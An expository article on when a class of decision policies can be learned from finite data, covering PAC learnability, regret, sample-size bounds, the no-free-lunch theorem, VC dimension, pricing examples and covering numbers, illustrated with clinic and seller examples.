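# Policy-Space Learnability: When a Class of Policies Can Be Learned from Finite Data

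## What does it mean to learn a policy space?

Policy-space learnability is a property of a set of candidate decision rules. The set is learnable if some method of picking a rule from sample data will, with high probability, pick one that performs nearly as well as the best rule in the set. It must be possible to fix the required sample size in advance, without knowing the population behind the data. The notion comes from computational learning theory, the study of how much data and computing a learning task takes. It is also used in statistical decision theory and econometrics, where the rules typically determine whom to treat, tax or enrol.

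Suppose a health service tests a treatment on a sample of patients, tossing a fair coin to decide whether each one receives it. For every patient, the service records some characteristics x (age, blood pressure and so on), the treatment d that the coin picked (1 for treatment, 0 for none) and an outcome y between 0 and 1, where higher is better. The service must then decide whom to treat in future, and its doctors have drawn up 100 candidate rules, such as treating everyone over 60, treating everyone with high blood pressure or treating nobody. Each rule is a policy, written γ, which assigns treatment or no treatment to every combination of characteristics, and the set of all 100 rules is the policy space, Γ.

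The value V(γ) of a policy γ is the average outcome in the whole population if the service followed γ. The regret of a chosen policy is the highest value of any policy on the list minus the value of the chosen one. If the best of the 100 rules has a value of 0.62 and the service chooses one with a value of 0.58, its regret is 0.04. Regret depends on the true values, so nobody can compute it from the trial, but one can still prove things about it.

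A learning rule, which econometricians call a statistical decision rule, is a function from samples to policies. For example, a learning rule might take the records of an entire clinical trial and return a policy, which then takes a patient and returns a treatment.

Those records don't directly show how a treated patient would have fared without treatment, so her case can't directly test a policy that would have left her untreated. Russell (2020), in *Policy Transforms and Learning Optimal Policies*, calls this the essential difference between choosing a policy and training a classifier. We can compare a classifier's guess with the right answer for every example in the sample, but we can't observe how a policy that was never in force would have performed, even on that sample.

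In a randomised trial, assigning treatment by coin flip lets us work around the problem. Policy γ scores 2y on a patient with outcome y if she received the treatment γ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. For a treated 62-year-old with outcome 0.8, the rule "treat everyone over 60" scores 1.6 and "treat nobody" scores 0. Each patient receives the treatment γ prescribes with probability one half, and the doubling makes up for the zeros, so the expected score is exactly V(γ). Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting because the factor 2 is the inverse of that probability.

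Each policy has a function that gives its payoff on a single observation (x, d, y). The set of these functions is the payoff class, and learning depends more on the size of this class than on the size of the policy space. If the trial recorded ages in whole years, the policies "treat above 60.2" and "treat above 60.7" have the same payoff function, so learning doesn't require distinguishing them.

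### The definition

A policy space Γ is probably approximately correct (PAC) learnable if the following holds:

A policy space is learnable if, for every tolerance c > 0 and every confidence κ strictly between 0 and 1, there is a sample size n₀ such that for every n ≥ n₀ some learning rule has regret of at most c with probability at least κ under every distribution P of the data.

"Approximately" refers to c and "probably" to κ. The probability is over the draw of the sample, because different patients or coin tosses could have led to a different choice. In the trial, "every distribution" covers every joint distribution of characteristics and outcomes, with and without treatment, as long as outcomes are between 0 and 1. The coin is part of the design, so it is the same under all of these distributions.

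The order of the quantifiers is essential to this definition. The sample size may depend on c and κ, and the learning rule may depend on c, κ and n, but neither may depend on P, because P is quantified last. If each distribution could have its own sample size, the property would be much weaker: regret would eventually become small, but nobody could say in advance how much data that would take. The health service has to decide how many patients to recruit before it has any data, so it cannot use a sample size that depends on the unknown P.

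The definition includes a tolerance because even two policies can have values that are arbitrarily close. If their values differ by a small amount Δ, reliably picking the better one takes a sample on the order of 1/Δ², so no finite sample size is enough for every distribution. With a tolerance of 0.05, either policy is acceptable when their values are within 0.05 of each other. The confidence must stay below 1 because an unrepresentative sample is always possible.

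One sample size can sometimes work for every distribution, and Valiant (1984) gave a simple example in *A Theory of the Learnable*. An urn contains a great many marbles of S types in unknown proportions, and we want a sample that includes every type except, at most, some rare ones that together make up no more than 1/h of the urn. Valiant proved that 2h(S + ln h) draws are enough to succeed with probability above 1 − 1/h. For ten types and h = 100, which allows the sample to miss 1 per cent of the urn, that comes to about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions. The same number works for any proportions because a type's share of the urn determines both how likely the sample is to miss it and how much its omission matters, so a type missed in 2,900 draws is probably too rare to matter.

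### Where the definition came from

Valiant's paper introduced the PAC model, although the name seems to have come later, from Angluin and Laird in 1988 by Russell's account. Valiant studied how to learn concepts, which are yes-or-no functions of true-or-false variables. The learner could request random positive examples of the concept, drawn from an arbitrary distribution, and could also ask an oracle whether a given case was an instance. A class of concepts was learnable if an algorithm could find, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, a program that gave no false positives and missed at most a fraction 1/h of the positive cases. The single parameter h replaces the two parameters c and κ used here, and Valiant remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise.

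That setting assumes that a correct answer exists and lies in the class. We can't assume this when choosing a policy. The decision-theoretic form of the model, which Russell credits to David Haussler's 1992 work, drops the assumption. The learner picks from a set of decision rules, each with an expected loss, and tries to come close to the smallest expected loss in the set. Learning theorists call this version agnostic. Princeton University's lecture notes *ERM, Finite Classes and the Uniform Convergence Property* contrast it with the "realizable" setting, which assumes that some member of the class makes no errors.

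In the agnostic setting, the health service can achieve low regret and still end up with a policy much worse than the best possible one. Suppose the treatment helps only patients with a certain genetic marker, and every rule on the list is an age cutoff. The best cutoff might have value 0.55, while treatment by marker would have value 0.70. A learning rule that chooses a policy worth 0.53 has regret of only 0.02, which is excellent by the definition, but its policy is worth 0.17 less than treatment by marker. Regret compares the chosen policy only with the best one on the list, so it doesn't measure the quality of the list itself. Adding policies can raise the best attainable value, but it also increases the amount of data needed to choose among them, as the calculation below makes exact.

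Russell introduced the idea to econometrics as "policy space learnability". His policies include not only treatment rules but any intervention on an economic system, such as a change in the factors that lead people to join a programme. His definition has a worst-case ("maximin") element for situations where even unlimited data would not determine a policy's payoff. In a randomised trial with known treatment probabilities, unlimited data would determine every policy's value, so his definition reduces to the one above.

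Valiant's definition also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time, that is, in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Russell omits this requirement and concedes that some readers will find the omission serious. Their concern is reasonable, because a class can be learnable in the statistical sense but infeasible to learn in practice. Valiant noted that if a cipher withstands an attacker who may choose which messages to see encrypted, then no feasible algorithm can learn the cipher's encoding function, even approximately. Yet there are only finitely many circuits of any given size, and for a finite set, as shown below, a finite sample always holds enough information to choose well. The rest of the theory here concerns only how much data learning requires, not how much computing time.

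### Wald's criterion

Statisticians judged learning rules long before 1984. Abraham Wald, whose book on statistical decision functions appeared in 1950, considered all mappings from data to actions and, as *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* recounts, measured the performance of each by an expected value across repeated samples, which he called risk. Applied to regret, Wald's approach averages regret over all the samples that the trial might have produced, whereas the PAC criterion uses a quantile, the level that regret stays below in, say, 95 per cent of samples.

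Wald's measure and the PAC criterion can rank learning rules differently. In an example with only one possible distribution, rule A has regret of 0.03 in every sample. Rule B finds the best policy in 96 per cent of samples and chooses a policy with regret 0.9 in the other 4 per cent. Average regret is 0.030 for A and 0.036 for B, so A is better on Wald's measure. At confidence 0.95, B is better on the PAC criterion because its 95 per cent quantile of regret is zero. At confidence 0.97, A is better because B's quantile is 0.9.

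The example gives some reason to prefer the average to a criterion that overlooks sufficiently rare disasters. But the average does not separately account for how widely regret varies from sample to sample. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) proposes transforming regret before averaging it, which stays within Wald's framework. Squaring regret gives a risk equal to the square of average regret plus the variance of regret. Rule A then scores 0.0009 and rule B 0.0324, a far wider margin than the plain averages gave.

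When outcomes are bounded, the same policy spaces are learnable whether we measure regret by a quantile or by its average, though the choice may affect which learning rule is best at a given sample size. If regret is at most c with probability κ and never exceeds 1, its average is at most c + (1 − κ). Conversely, Markov's inequality bounds the probability that regret exceeds c by the average regret divided by c. So a learning rule that drives one measure to zero uniformly over all distributions also drives the other to zero. Russell uses the PAC version because it fits directly with concentration inequalities, the standard bounds on how far a sample average can stray from its expectation.

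### A finite list is always learnable

Those inequalities settle the health service's case. The natural learning rule is to compute each policy's average score in the trial, Vₙ(γ), and choose the policy with the highest average. This is empirical risk minimisation with the sign reversed, because the service maximises outcomes instead of minimising losses.

The winner's average score may overstate how good the policy is. Among 100 policies, some are bound to be lucky in this sample, and the winner may have come top partly through luck as well as merit. The proof therefore has to control the errors of all 100 at once.

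Let γ* be the best policy on the list and γ̂ the one with the highest sample average. The regret of choosing γ̂ splits into three parts:

V(γ*) − V(γ̂) = (V(γ*) − Vₙ(γ*)) + (Vₙ(γ*) − Vₙ(γ̂)) + (Vₙ(γ̂) − V(γ̂)).

The middle part is never positive, because γ̂ has the highest sample average. Each outer part is the gap between one policy's value and its sample average. If G is the largest such gap on the list, regret is at most 2G. So regret is at most c whenever every gap is at most c/2.

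A single policy's scores are independent across patients and lie between 0 and 2. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that the average of n independent quantities, each confined to an interval of length b, differs from its expectation by more than t. The bound is 2·exp(−2nt²/b²), which becomes 2·exp(−nc²/8) when b = 2 and t = c/2.

For the whole list, use the union bound, which is just the fact that the probability of at least one of several mishaps is no more than the sum of their probabilities. With K policies, the probability that any gap exceeds c/2 is at most 2K·exp(−nc²/8). Setting this equal to 1 − κ and solving for n gives the sample size:

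n ≥ (8/c²) · ln(2K/(1 − κ)).

The formula does not include the distribution P, because Hoeffding's inequality depends only on the range of the scores. The same n therefore works for every population, as the definition requires, so every finite policy space is PAC learnable in this trial.

With a tolerance of c = 0.05, the factor 8/c² is 3,200. For 100 policies and confidence 0.95, the logarithm is ln 4,000, or about 8.29, so the service needs about 26,500 patients. If the doctors propose 10,000 policies instead, the logarithm rises to 12.90 and the requirement to about 41,300. A list a hundred times as long therefore requires only a little over 50% more patients. Halving the tolerance to 0.025 has a much larger effect, quadrupling the sample to about 106,000 for the original 100 policies. Raising the confidence from 0.95 to 0.99 has a smaller effect, increasing the requirement from 26,500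 to about 31,700.

These are large trials. For a service with 1,000 patients and 100 policies, the formula guarantees only that regret will stay below about 0.26, which is weak on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the calculated sample sizes are sufficient, and smaller ones may be enough. A bad choice requires the sample either to understate γ* by more than c/2 or to overstate some other policy by more than c/2. We therefore need to guard against only 100 one-sided errors, rather than the 200 counted above, which reduces the required sample to about 24,300. The requirement is also high because the guarantee must hold for the least favourable population, and the actual one may be much more favourable.

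The formula fails when the list of policies is infinite, which is common. For example, "treat everyone above age a" is a different policy for every real number a. If ages are recorded in whole years from 18 to 90, this causes no problem, because the infinitely many cutoffs yield only 74 distinct payoff functions and we can set K = 74. If ages are exact, there are infinitely many payoff functions, so K is infinite and the bound is useless. Still, it seems the service should be able to learn a good age cutoff. Cutoffs at 60 years and at 60 years and one day assign almost everyone the same treatment, so their sample averages rise and fall nearly together, but the union bound adds a full error probability for each. A better measure of size for infinite policy spaces would count such near-duplicates once.

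## When can no rule learn a policy space, even in a simple setting?

Some infinite policy spaces are not learnable, because every learning rule fails on some population, however large the sample. The examples below each involve a single decision, and the data show what any policy would have earned on every past case. The failures therefore come from the policy space and its payoffs, not from missing information or from decisions taken in sequence.

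Suppose a clinic must decide which patients with a chest infection should receive antibiotics. For each of n past patients, it has characteristics x and a laboratory result, received too late to guide treatment, that showed whether antibiotics were the right choice. A policy's payoff on a patient is 1 if it prescribes the right action and 0 otherwise, so its value is the share of patients it gets right. The clinic can score any policy on any past patient without the weighting that the health service needed in its trial.

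### All yes-or-no rules

Suppose the clinic does not want to rule out any policy, so its policy space contains every function that assigns "treat" or "don't treat" to each possible x. Suppose also that x can take infinitely many values, as an exact body temperature can. Each value of x is a type.

For any sample size n and any learning rule, we can build a population on which the rule does badly. We choose 2n equally likely types and, for each type, toss a fair coin once to decide the right action for all patients of that type. One policy in the space matches all 2n results, so the best attainable value is 1, and any other policy's regret is the share of types it gets wrong.

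A sample of n patients includes at most n types, so at least half the types never appear in it. Because the coins are independent, the sample holds no information about the right action for these types, and the chosen policy gets each of them wrong with probability one half. Its expected regret is therefore at least ½ × ½ = ¼.

This expectation averages over both the coin tosses and the samples. If the average over all patterns of right actions is at least 1/4, at least one pattern must have an expected regret of 1/4 or more. Fixing that pattern removes the coin tosses and leaves a single distribution on which the learning rule fails.

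Regret never exceeds 1, so this average implies a minimum probability of large regret. If regret exceeds 1/8 with probability p, expected regret is at most p + (1 − p)/8, which reaches 1/4 only if p is at least 1/7. Course notes from the University of British Columbia call this step "reverse Markov" because it limits the chance of a small value, whereas Markov's inequality limits the chance of a large one. Since 1/7 is more than 10 per cent, at every sample size, every learning rule has some population on which its regret exceeds 1/8 more than 10 per cent of the time. The definition of learnability therefore fails at tolerance 1/8 and confidence 0.9.

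This is the no-free-lunch theorem as stated in *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014). *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises it for a computer proof checker. The bad population depends on the learning rule. A rule that ignores the data and always returns the policy matching that population's pattern has no regret on it, but it fails on other populations.

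We can also raise the lower bound of 1/4 by spreading the population over more types. With kn types instead of 2n, the same argument gives an expected regret of at least 1/2 − 1/(2k). With 100 patients and a million equally likely types, the sample misses at least 999,900 types, and the chosen policy almost certainly gets about half of them wrong, as tossing coins would.

The definition of learnability covers every distribution, including populations like these that may seem contrived. Patients with temperatures of 38.1 and 38.2 degrees usually need the same treatment, but a space of all yes-or-no rules doesn't build in the assumption that similar patients need similar treatment. A clinic that makes this assumption can restrict its policy space, for example to temperature cutoffs. On the coin-toss population with many types, even the best cutoff is right for only slightly more than half of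 them, so a learner that picks a cutoff does almost as well as the best one. The restriction makes learning possible because the learner only has to come close to the best cutoff, rather than the best of all rules.

With finitely many types, the space of all yes-or-no rules is finite and therefore learnable, but the sample may have to be very large. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each patient make 1,048,576 types. No learning rule can then guarantee regret of at most 1/8 with confidence 0.9 from 524,288 patients or fewer, by the argument above. The formula for finite lists, adjusted for payoffs between 0 and 1, shows that about 93 million patients are enough. Each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of types, and both figures double with it.

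### Shattering and the VC dimension

The proof needed only enough policies to match every pattern of right actions on 2n types, not the whole space of yes-or-no rules. A policy space *shatters* a set of m points if its policies produce all 2^m patterns of yes and no on them. The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension is the size of the largest set that the space shatters, or infinity if the space shatters sets of every size.

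Temperature cutoffs of the form "treat everyone above a" have VC dimension 1. A cutoff can be set to treat or not treat any single patient, but no cutoff treats a patient at 38 degrees and leaves one at 39 untreated. Intervals ("treat everyone between a and b") have VC dimension 2, because no interval includes the lowest and highest of three points while leaving out the middle one. Rectangles on two measurements, such as temperature and blood pressure, have VC dimension 4. In any group of five patients, at most four are needed to cover the lowest and highest readings on each measurement, and any rectangle that contains those patients also contains the rest.

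If a policy space has infinite VC dimension, then for every n it shatters some set of 2n points. We can place the population on those points and repeat the proof, so no such space is PAC learnable when the payoff is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also prove the converse for these payoffs, that every policy space with finite VC dimension is PAC learnable. The impossibility result depends on the kind of payoff. If antibiotics made no difference to anyone, all policies would have the same payoff and there would be nothing to learn.

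A method with infinite VC dimension can still perform well on a given population. The nearest-neighbour method, for example, copies the right action from the most similar past patient. Its VC dimension is infinite because it can reproduce any pattern on a sample, yet Burges (1998), in *A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition*, points out that it can still perform well. With such a method, however, the clinic cannot fix in advance a sample size that will be enough for every population.

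Some spaces with infinite VC dimension still allow a weaker guarantee. Suppose each of the clinic's policies treats a patient when a polynomial in her temperature is positive, and the polynomial can have any degree. Polynomials of degree r give a VC dimension of r + 1, so the combined space has infinite VC dimension and is not PAC learnable. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show that a learning rule can come close to any given polynomial policy if the required sample size may depend on that policy, a property they call nonuniform learnability. Coming close to a policy of degree 3 takes fewer patients than coming close to one of degree 30. This guarantee is of limited use for planning a study, because the clinic does not know in advance which degree it will need. The space of all yes-or-no rules on an infinite set of types is not even nonuniformly learnable.

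### A space with one parameter

A policy space can have infinite VC dimension with only one parameter, so counting parameters, such as the coefficients of a polynomial, is not a reliable way to judge a policy space. Burges gives an example that he credits to E. Levin and J.S. Denker. Suppose x is a single number, and the policy is to treat if sin(ωx) > 0. The only parameter is ω, which sets how quickly the policy alternates between treating and not treating as x increases.

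For example, three patients might have x = 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. To produce a given pattern, we start with 1, then add 10 if the first patient should go untreated, 100 if the second should, and 1,000 if the third should. Multiplying the total by π gives ω. The eight possible patterns work out as follows.

| Wanted at x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 | ω/π | ωx/π for the three patients |
|---|---|---|
| treat, treat, treat | 1 | 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 |
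| don't, treat, treat | 11 | 1.1, 0.11, 0.011 |
| treat, don't, treat | 101 | 10.1, 1.01, 0.101 |
| treat, treat, don't | 1,001 | 100.1, 10.01, 1.001 |
| don't, don't, treat | 111 | 11.1, 1.11, 0.111 |
| don't, treat, don't | 1,011 | 101.1, 10.11, 1.011 |
| treat, don't, don't | 1,101 | 110.1, 11.01, 1.101 |
| don't, don't, don't | 1,111 | 111.1, 11.11, 1.111 |

The sine is positive when ωx/π lies between an even number and the next odd one, and negative when it lies between an odd number and the next even one. So the policy treats a patient if the whole-number part in the last column is even. Multiplying by 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 shifts the decimal point so that the digit we chose for that patient lands in the units place, where it alone determines whether the whole-number part is even or odd. A fourth patient at x = 0.0001 needs one more digit, and we can keep adding patients this way without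 limit.

All these points lie between 0 and 0.1, so the VC dimension is infinite even when x is restricted to a bounded range. MLweb's *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives the general proof for x between 0 and 2π. An infinite VC dimension requires only one shattered set of each size, so it remains infinite even though some sets cannot be shattered. Burges shows, for example, that no ω produces the pattern treat, treat, don't, treat on the points 1, 2, 3 and 4. Russell uses a similar sine function in an economic model, in one of his two examples of policy spaces that he says may not be learnable.

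The construction relies on measuring x with unlimited precision. To shatter 40 points this way, the clinic would have to record x to 40 decimal places. If it records x between 0 and 1 to only three decimals, there are 1,001 possible readings. As ω increases, the policy changes only when the sine crosses zero at one of these readings, which happens about a million times before the sequence of policies repeats. The family therefore contains at most about two million different policies, counting those at the crossings and those between them. For a tolerance of 0.05 and confidence of 0.95, the formula for finite lists gives a sufficient sample of about 14,600 patients.

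The clinic could instead keep x exact and cap ω at some number W. For x above 0 and no greater than 1, the policy then switches between treating and not treating at most W/π times, so the VC dimension is at most W/π + 1. The family has one parameter in either case, but its learnability depends on how many patterns that parameter can produce.

### A price without a ceiling

Choosing a single price looks much easier. A seller offers an item at price p, and a buyer who values it at v buys if v is at least p. The payoff is p if the buyer buys and 0 if not. The seller knows the values of n past buyers, so she can compute what any price would have earned from them. A price is a cutoff on buyers' values, and cutoffs have VC dimension 1.

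Suppose each buyer's value is 10/q with probability q and 1 otherwise. If q = 1/10,000, a price of 100,000 sells to one buyer in 10,000 and earns an average of 10 per buyer, the most any price can earn. A price of 1 sells to everyone and earns 1 per buyer. But a sample of 1,000 buyers contains only buyers with value 1 with probability (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90 per cent. A seller who sees such a sample and charges 1 has a regret of 9.

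A price of 100,000 would have no regret on this population, but the seller has to choose her learning rule before she knows q. If q were 1/1,000,000, the rare buyers would pay 10 million, and a price of 100,000 would earn only 0.1 per buyer. The same problem affects every rule. Let p₀ be the price that a rule sets after a sample of n ones. Because p₀ doesn't depend on q, we can choose a population with q smaller than both 1/p₀ and 1/(10n). On that population, the sample contains only ones at least 90 per cent of the time, and the rule then sets p₀. If p₀ is 1 or less, it earns at most 1. If p₀ is above 1, only the rare buyers pay it, and it earns p₀ × q, which is less than 1. The best price still earns 10, so regret is at least 9.

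Every learning rule therefore fails at every sample size. A larger tolerance does not help, because if we replace the 10 in the example with 1,000, regret is at least 999. *The Sample Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (Cole and Roughgarden, 2015) uses a similar family, in which the value is M² with probability 1/M and 0 otherwise. The best price earns M, but when M is large the sample probably contains only zeros, so the seller can only guess at M.

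In Valiant's urn, a type that a large sample missed was probably too rare to matter. But in the pricing example, one buyer in 10,000 accounts for all the revenue at the best price, and the sample can easily miss such buyers. Hoeffding's inequality gives no finite sample size here, because the size it requires grows with the square of the payoff's range, and the range has no limit. A guarantee that covers every distribution of buyers' values therefore needs bounded payoffs.

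### What makes pricing learnable

If no buyer's value exceeds a known number H, the seller can learn a good price. A general result that Morgenstern and Roughgarden (2015), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Near-Optimal Auctions*, apply to auctions gives a sufficient sample size proportional to

(H/c)² · (d · ln(H/c) + ln(1/(1 − κ))).

Here d is the pseudo-dimension, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued payoffs. A policy space shatters a set of observations if we can assign each one a target payoff so that, for every subset of the observations, some policy reaches the targets on exactly that subset. The pseudo-dimension is the largest number of observations the policy space can shatter.

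For single prices, d is 2. A price p reaches a positive target r on a buyer with value v exactly when p lies between r and v, so each buyer corresponds to an interval of prices. Two overlapping intervals can produce all four patterns. Three intervals have six endpoints, which yield at most seven patterns, one short of the eight required. d stays 2 however large H is, so the trouble with unbounded prices comes entirely from the size of the payoffs.

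The seller could also cap her own prices at H and assume nothing about buyers. Payoffs then cannot exceed H, and the space is learnable, but regret is measured only against prices up to H. In the original example with a cap of 1,000, the best permitted price is 1. Charging it gives her zero regret, but only a tenth of the revenue she would earn at a price of 100,000.

With several bidders, the policy is an auction, and the space of possible auctions is much richer. Morgenstern and Roughgarden restrict it by giving each bidder only t price thresholds. For k bidders, the pseudo-dimension of this space is at most proportional to kt · log(kt). More thresholds require more data but allow better auctions. For a single item and bidders with independent values between 1 and H, a t on the order of H/ε is enough for some auction in the space to earn within a fraction ε of the best possible revenue.

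Cole and Roughgarden instead leave values unbounded and restrict the shape of their distribution. Economists call a distribution of values regular if the curve of revenue against the share of buyers who buy is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. The distribution in the pricing example is far from regular. Revenue is 10 when one buyer in 10,000 buys, but selling to slightly more buyers requires cutting the price to 1, which reduces revenue to almost nothing.

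When the distribution of buyers' values is regular, charging the value of one past buyer earns, on average, at least half the best possible revenue, as Huang, Mansour and Roughgarden (2014) note in *Making the Most of Your Samples*. The share of buyers who would pay a randomly drawn buyer's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average revenue is the area under the curve of revenue against that share. Regularity makes this curve concave, so if its peak height is R, it has at least a triangle of area R/2 beneath it.

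A seller needs more data to come within a small fraction ε of the best revenue. Ignoring logarithmic factors, Huang and colleagues find that the required sample size grows as 1/ε³ for regular distributions and as H/ε² for arbitrary values between 1 and H. It grows only as 1/ε^1.5 if the distribution also has a monotone hazard rate, which rules out tails heavier than an exponential distribution's. With such a distribution, the best price sells to at least 37 per cent of buyers, so the seller never depends on a few rare buyers. Finding a nearly best price then takes less data than accurately estimating the revenue of one price, because a sample that understates the revenue of the best price probably also understates that of nearby prices.

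These guarantees do not cover every distribution, and even a mixture of two ordinary groups of buyers can violate regularity. Huang and colleagues therefore also consider a seller who compares her revenue only with the revenue from prices that at least a share s of buyers would accept. About 1/(sε²) observations are then enough for any distribution. With s = 1/100, the price of 100,000 is excluded from the comparison.

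All of this assumes that the seller sees past buyers' values, but often she sees only whether each buyer accepted the price offered. *Pricing Query Complexity of Multiplicative Revenue Approximation* (Tang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) shows that no finite number of such offers is enough unless she has some information about the scale of the values, even if she knows that they follow an exponential distribution. Seeing one buyer's actual value provides enough information if the distribution is regular, but not if it is arbitrary, because that value may be a 1 from a population whose best price depends on rare buyers. If she knows that all values lie between 1 and H, the number of offers she needs grows as H/ε³, compared with H/ε² when she can see the values.

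## How do covering and packing numbers measure the size of a policy space?

Covering numbers measure the size of a policy space by counting policies with nearly equal payoffs as one. They distinguish the learnable temperature cutoffs from the unlearnable sine rules, even though both families are infinite and have one parameter. They also apply to policies that are not yes-or-no rules, such as those that set prices or doses.

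### Covers and packings

Let f and g be the payoff functions of two policies, so that f(z) and g(z) are what the policies earn on an observation z. The root-mean-square distance between them is

‖f − g‖ = √E[(f(z) − g(z))²],

where E is the average over the population.

If x is uniform on [0,1], two of the clinic's cutoff rules, "treat if x ≥ t" and "treat if x ≥ t'", disagree only on patients with x between the cutoffs, who make up a share |t − t'| of all patients. The payoff is 1 for the right action and 0 for the wrong one. Exactly one rule is right for each patient they disagree on, so their payoffs differ by 1 there and are equal for everyone else. The distance between the rules is therefore √|t − t'|. For example, the rules with cutoffs 0.30 and 0.31 are 0.1 apart.

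The ball of radius ε around a payoff function contains every member of the class within distance ε of it. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of such balls, with centres in the class, that together contain the whole class. For the cutoffs at ε = 0.1, the ball around t contains all cutoffs within 0.01 of t, an interval of length 0.02. It takes 50 of these intervals to cover [0,1], so N(0.1) = 50. If the clinic accepts an error of 0.1 in this distance, it can consider 50 cutoffs instead of infinitely many.

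The packing number M(ε) is the largest number of members that lie pairwise more than ε apart. At ε = 0.1, neighbouring cutoffs must be more than 0.01 apart. A hundred of them fit into [0,1] and 101 do not, so M(0.1) = 100. At ε = 0.2 the gaps must exceed 0.04, which gives M(0.2) = 25. The chain 25 ≤ 50 ≤ 100 is a case of a general inequality:

M(2ε) ≤ N(ε) ≤ M(ε).

For the left half, take any packing at 2ε and any cover at ε. Two members of the packing cannot share a ball, because both would lie within ε of its centre and so within 2ε of each other. The cover therefore has at least as many balls as the packing has members. For the right half, take a largest possible packing at ε. Every function in the class lies within ε of some member of the packing, since otherwise we could add it to get a larger packing. Balls of radius ε around the members therefore cover the class, as MIT OpenCourseWare's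 *VC subgraph classes of functions. Packing and covering numbers* also shows.

The inequality lets us bound N(ε) from below, which is otherwise hard because we would have to rule out every smaller cover. For example, consider the sine rules with frequencies ω = 2π, 4π, 8π, .... If x is uniform on [0,1], any two of these rules disagree on exactly half the patients, so their payoffs are √½, or about 0.71, apart. These rules form an infinite packing at distance 0.7, so no finite number of balls of radius 0.35 covers the sine rules.

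Some authors allow centres outside the class. A rule that tosses a coin for patients with x between 0.30 and 0.34 has an expected payoff of ½ on each of them, so it is exactly 0.1 from every cutoff in that range. With such centres, 25 balls cover the cutoffs instead of 50. The convention matters little for the theory, because we can replace each outside centre with a class member from its ball and still cover the class by doubling the radius.

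Metric entropy is the logarithm of the covering number, which is ln 50 ≈ 3.9 in the example. The logarithm is the natural scale because the sample size needed for a finite list of K policies depends on K only through ln K. The idea goes back to *ε-entropy and ε-capacity of sets in function spaces* (Kolmogorov and Tikhomirov, 1959), where ε-entropy is the logarithm of the covering number and ε-capacity is the logarithm of the packing number. In base 2, the entropy is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to locate a policy to within ε. For the cutoffs at ε = 0.1, six questions are enough.

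One can also fix the number of balls and find the smallest radius at which they still cover the space. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls this radius an entropy number. For the cutoffs, it is 1/√(2N) with N balls, so halving the radius from 0.1 to 0.05 requires 200 balls instead of 50, while the entropy rises only from 3.9 to 5.3.

### Which distance to use

The distance above depends on the population, which the clinic does not know. If no patient has a temperature between 38.0 and 38.1 degrees, the distance between cutoffs at those two values is zero. In another population, the same two cutoffs may lead to different decisions for most patients.

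The clinic can compute a distance from its data by averaging the squared differences over the n sampled points instead of the population. If 1,000 patients all have different temperatures, the cutoffs produce 1,001 treatment patterns. A ball of radius 0.1 contains the patterns that differ from its centre on at most 10 patients. There are at most 21 of these, so 48 balls are enough to cover all the patterns. But to find a sample size that works for every distribution, we must bound the covering number for the worst possible sample of n points. Russell uses this worst-case covering number, and his definition allows samples with repeated points.

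For cutoffs, the packing number gives such a bound. When the cutoffs in any packing at radius 0.1 are put in increasing order, each neighbouring pair disagrees on more than 1 per cent of the sample, and no two of these pairs disagree on the same patient. There are therefore fewer than 100 pairs and at most 100 cutoffs. Since N(0.1) ≤ M(0.1), 100 balls are enough for any sample, whatever its size. The same argument gives at most 1/ε² balls, rounded up, at any radius ε.

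The uniform distance between f and g is their largest difference on any observation. It is at least as large as every population or sample distance, so a cover in uniform distance works for all of them. But a finite cover in uniform distance often doesn't exist. For example, policies with different cutoffs always disagree about some x, so their uniform distance is 1 however close the cutoffs are.

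Continuous functions can fail in the same way. *Entropies of sets of functions of bounded variation* gives the example of the ramps min(mx, 1) for m = 1, 2, 3, …, which rise from 0 to 1 and then stay flat. If one slope is at least double another, the two ramps differ by at least ½ somewhere, so the slopes 1, 2, 4, 8, … form an infinite packing at any radius below ½. But every ramp with a slope of 34 or more lies within 0.1 of the constant 1 in root-mean-square distance with x uniform, because it differs from 1 only on a short interval.

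### Yes-or-no rules

For two yes-or-no rules, the squared difference is 1 at a point where they disagree and 0 where they agree. Their squared root-mean-square distance on a sample is therefore the share of points on which they disagree, known as the Hamming distance. A root-mean-square radius of ε is the same as a Hamming radius of δ = ε², so ε = 0.1 allows disagreement on at most 1 per cent of the points.

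The first example is the space of all yes-or-no rules, which the clinic could not learn. This space produces 2^100 patterns on 100 distinct points. A Hamming ball of radius 0.01 contains only 101 of them, namely its centre and the 100 patterns that differ from it at one point, so covering the space takes more than 10^28 balls. On n points, the entropy at this radius lies between 0.63n and 0.70n. It therefore grows in proportion to n, which is too fast to satisfy the entropy growth condition in the next section. Any policy space with infinite VC dimension shatters at least one sample of every size, so its entropy on that sample is just as large.

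If the VC dimension d is finite, the entropy has a bound that does not depend on the sample size n. To see why, suppose M rules pairwise disagree on more than a share δ of the sample, and m of the sample points are drawn at random. Any two of the rules agree on all m points with probability at most (1 − δ)^m, which is at most e^(−δm). There are fewer than M²/2 pairs, so if m is about 2 ln(M)/δ, the probability that some pair agrees on every drawn point is below one half. The M rules must therefore produce M different patterns on some choice of m points. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension d produces at most (em/d)^d patterns on m points. Hence M is at most (2e · ln(M)/(dδ))^d, and solving for ln M gives a bound of about 1.6 · d · ln(2e/δ).

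David Haussler sharpened this in 1995. In the form stated by Athey and Wager (2021), in *Supplement to "Policy Learning with Observational Data"*, his bound is

ln N ≤ d · ln(2e/δ) + ln(d + 1) + 1

for every finite set of points. For rectangles on two measurements, which have d = 4, the entropy at δ = 0.01 is at most 27.8. The bound can be loose for a particular class. For single cutoffs it allows almost 3,000 balls at this radius, when 100 are always enough.

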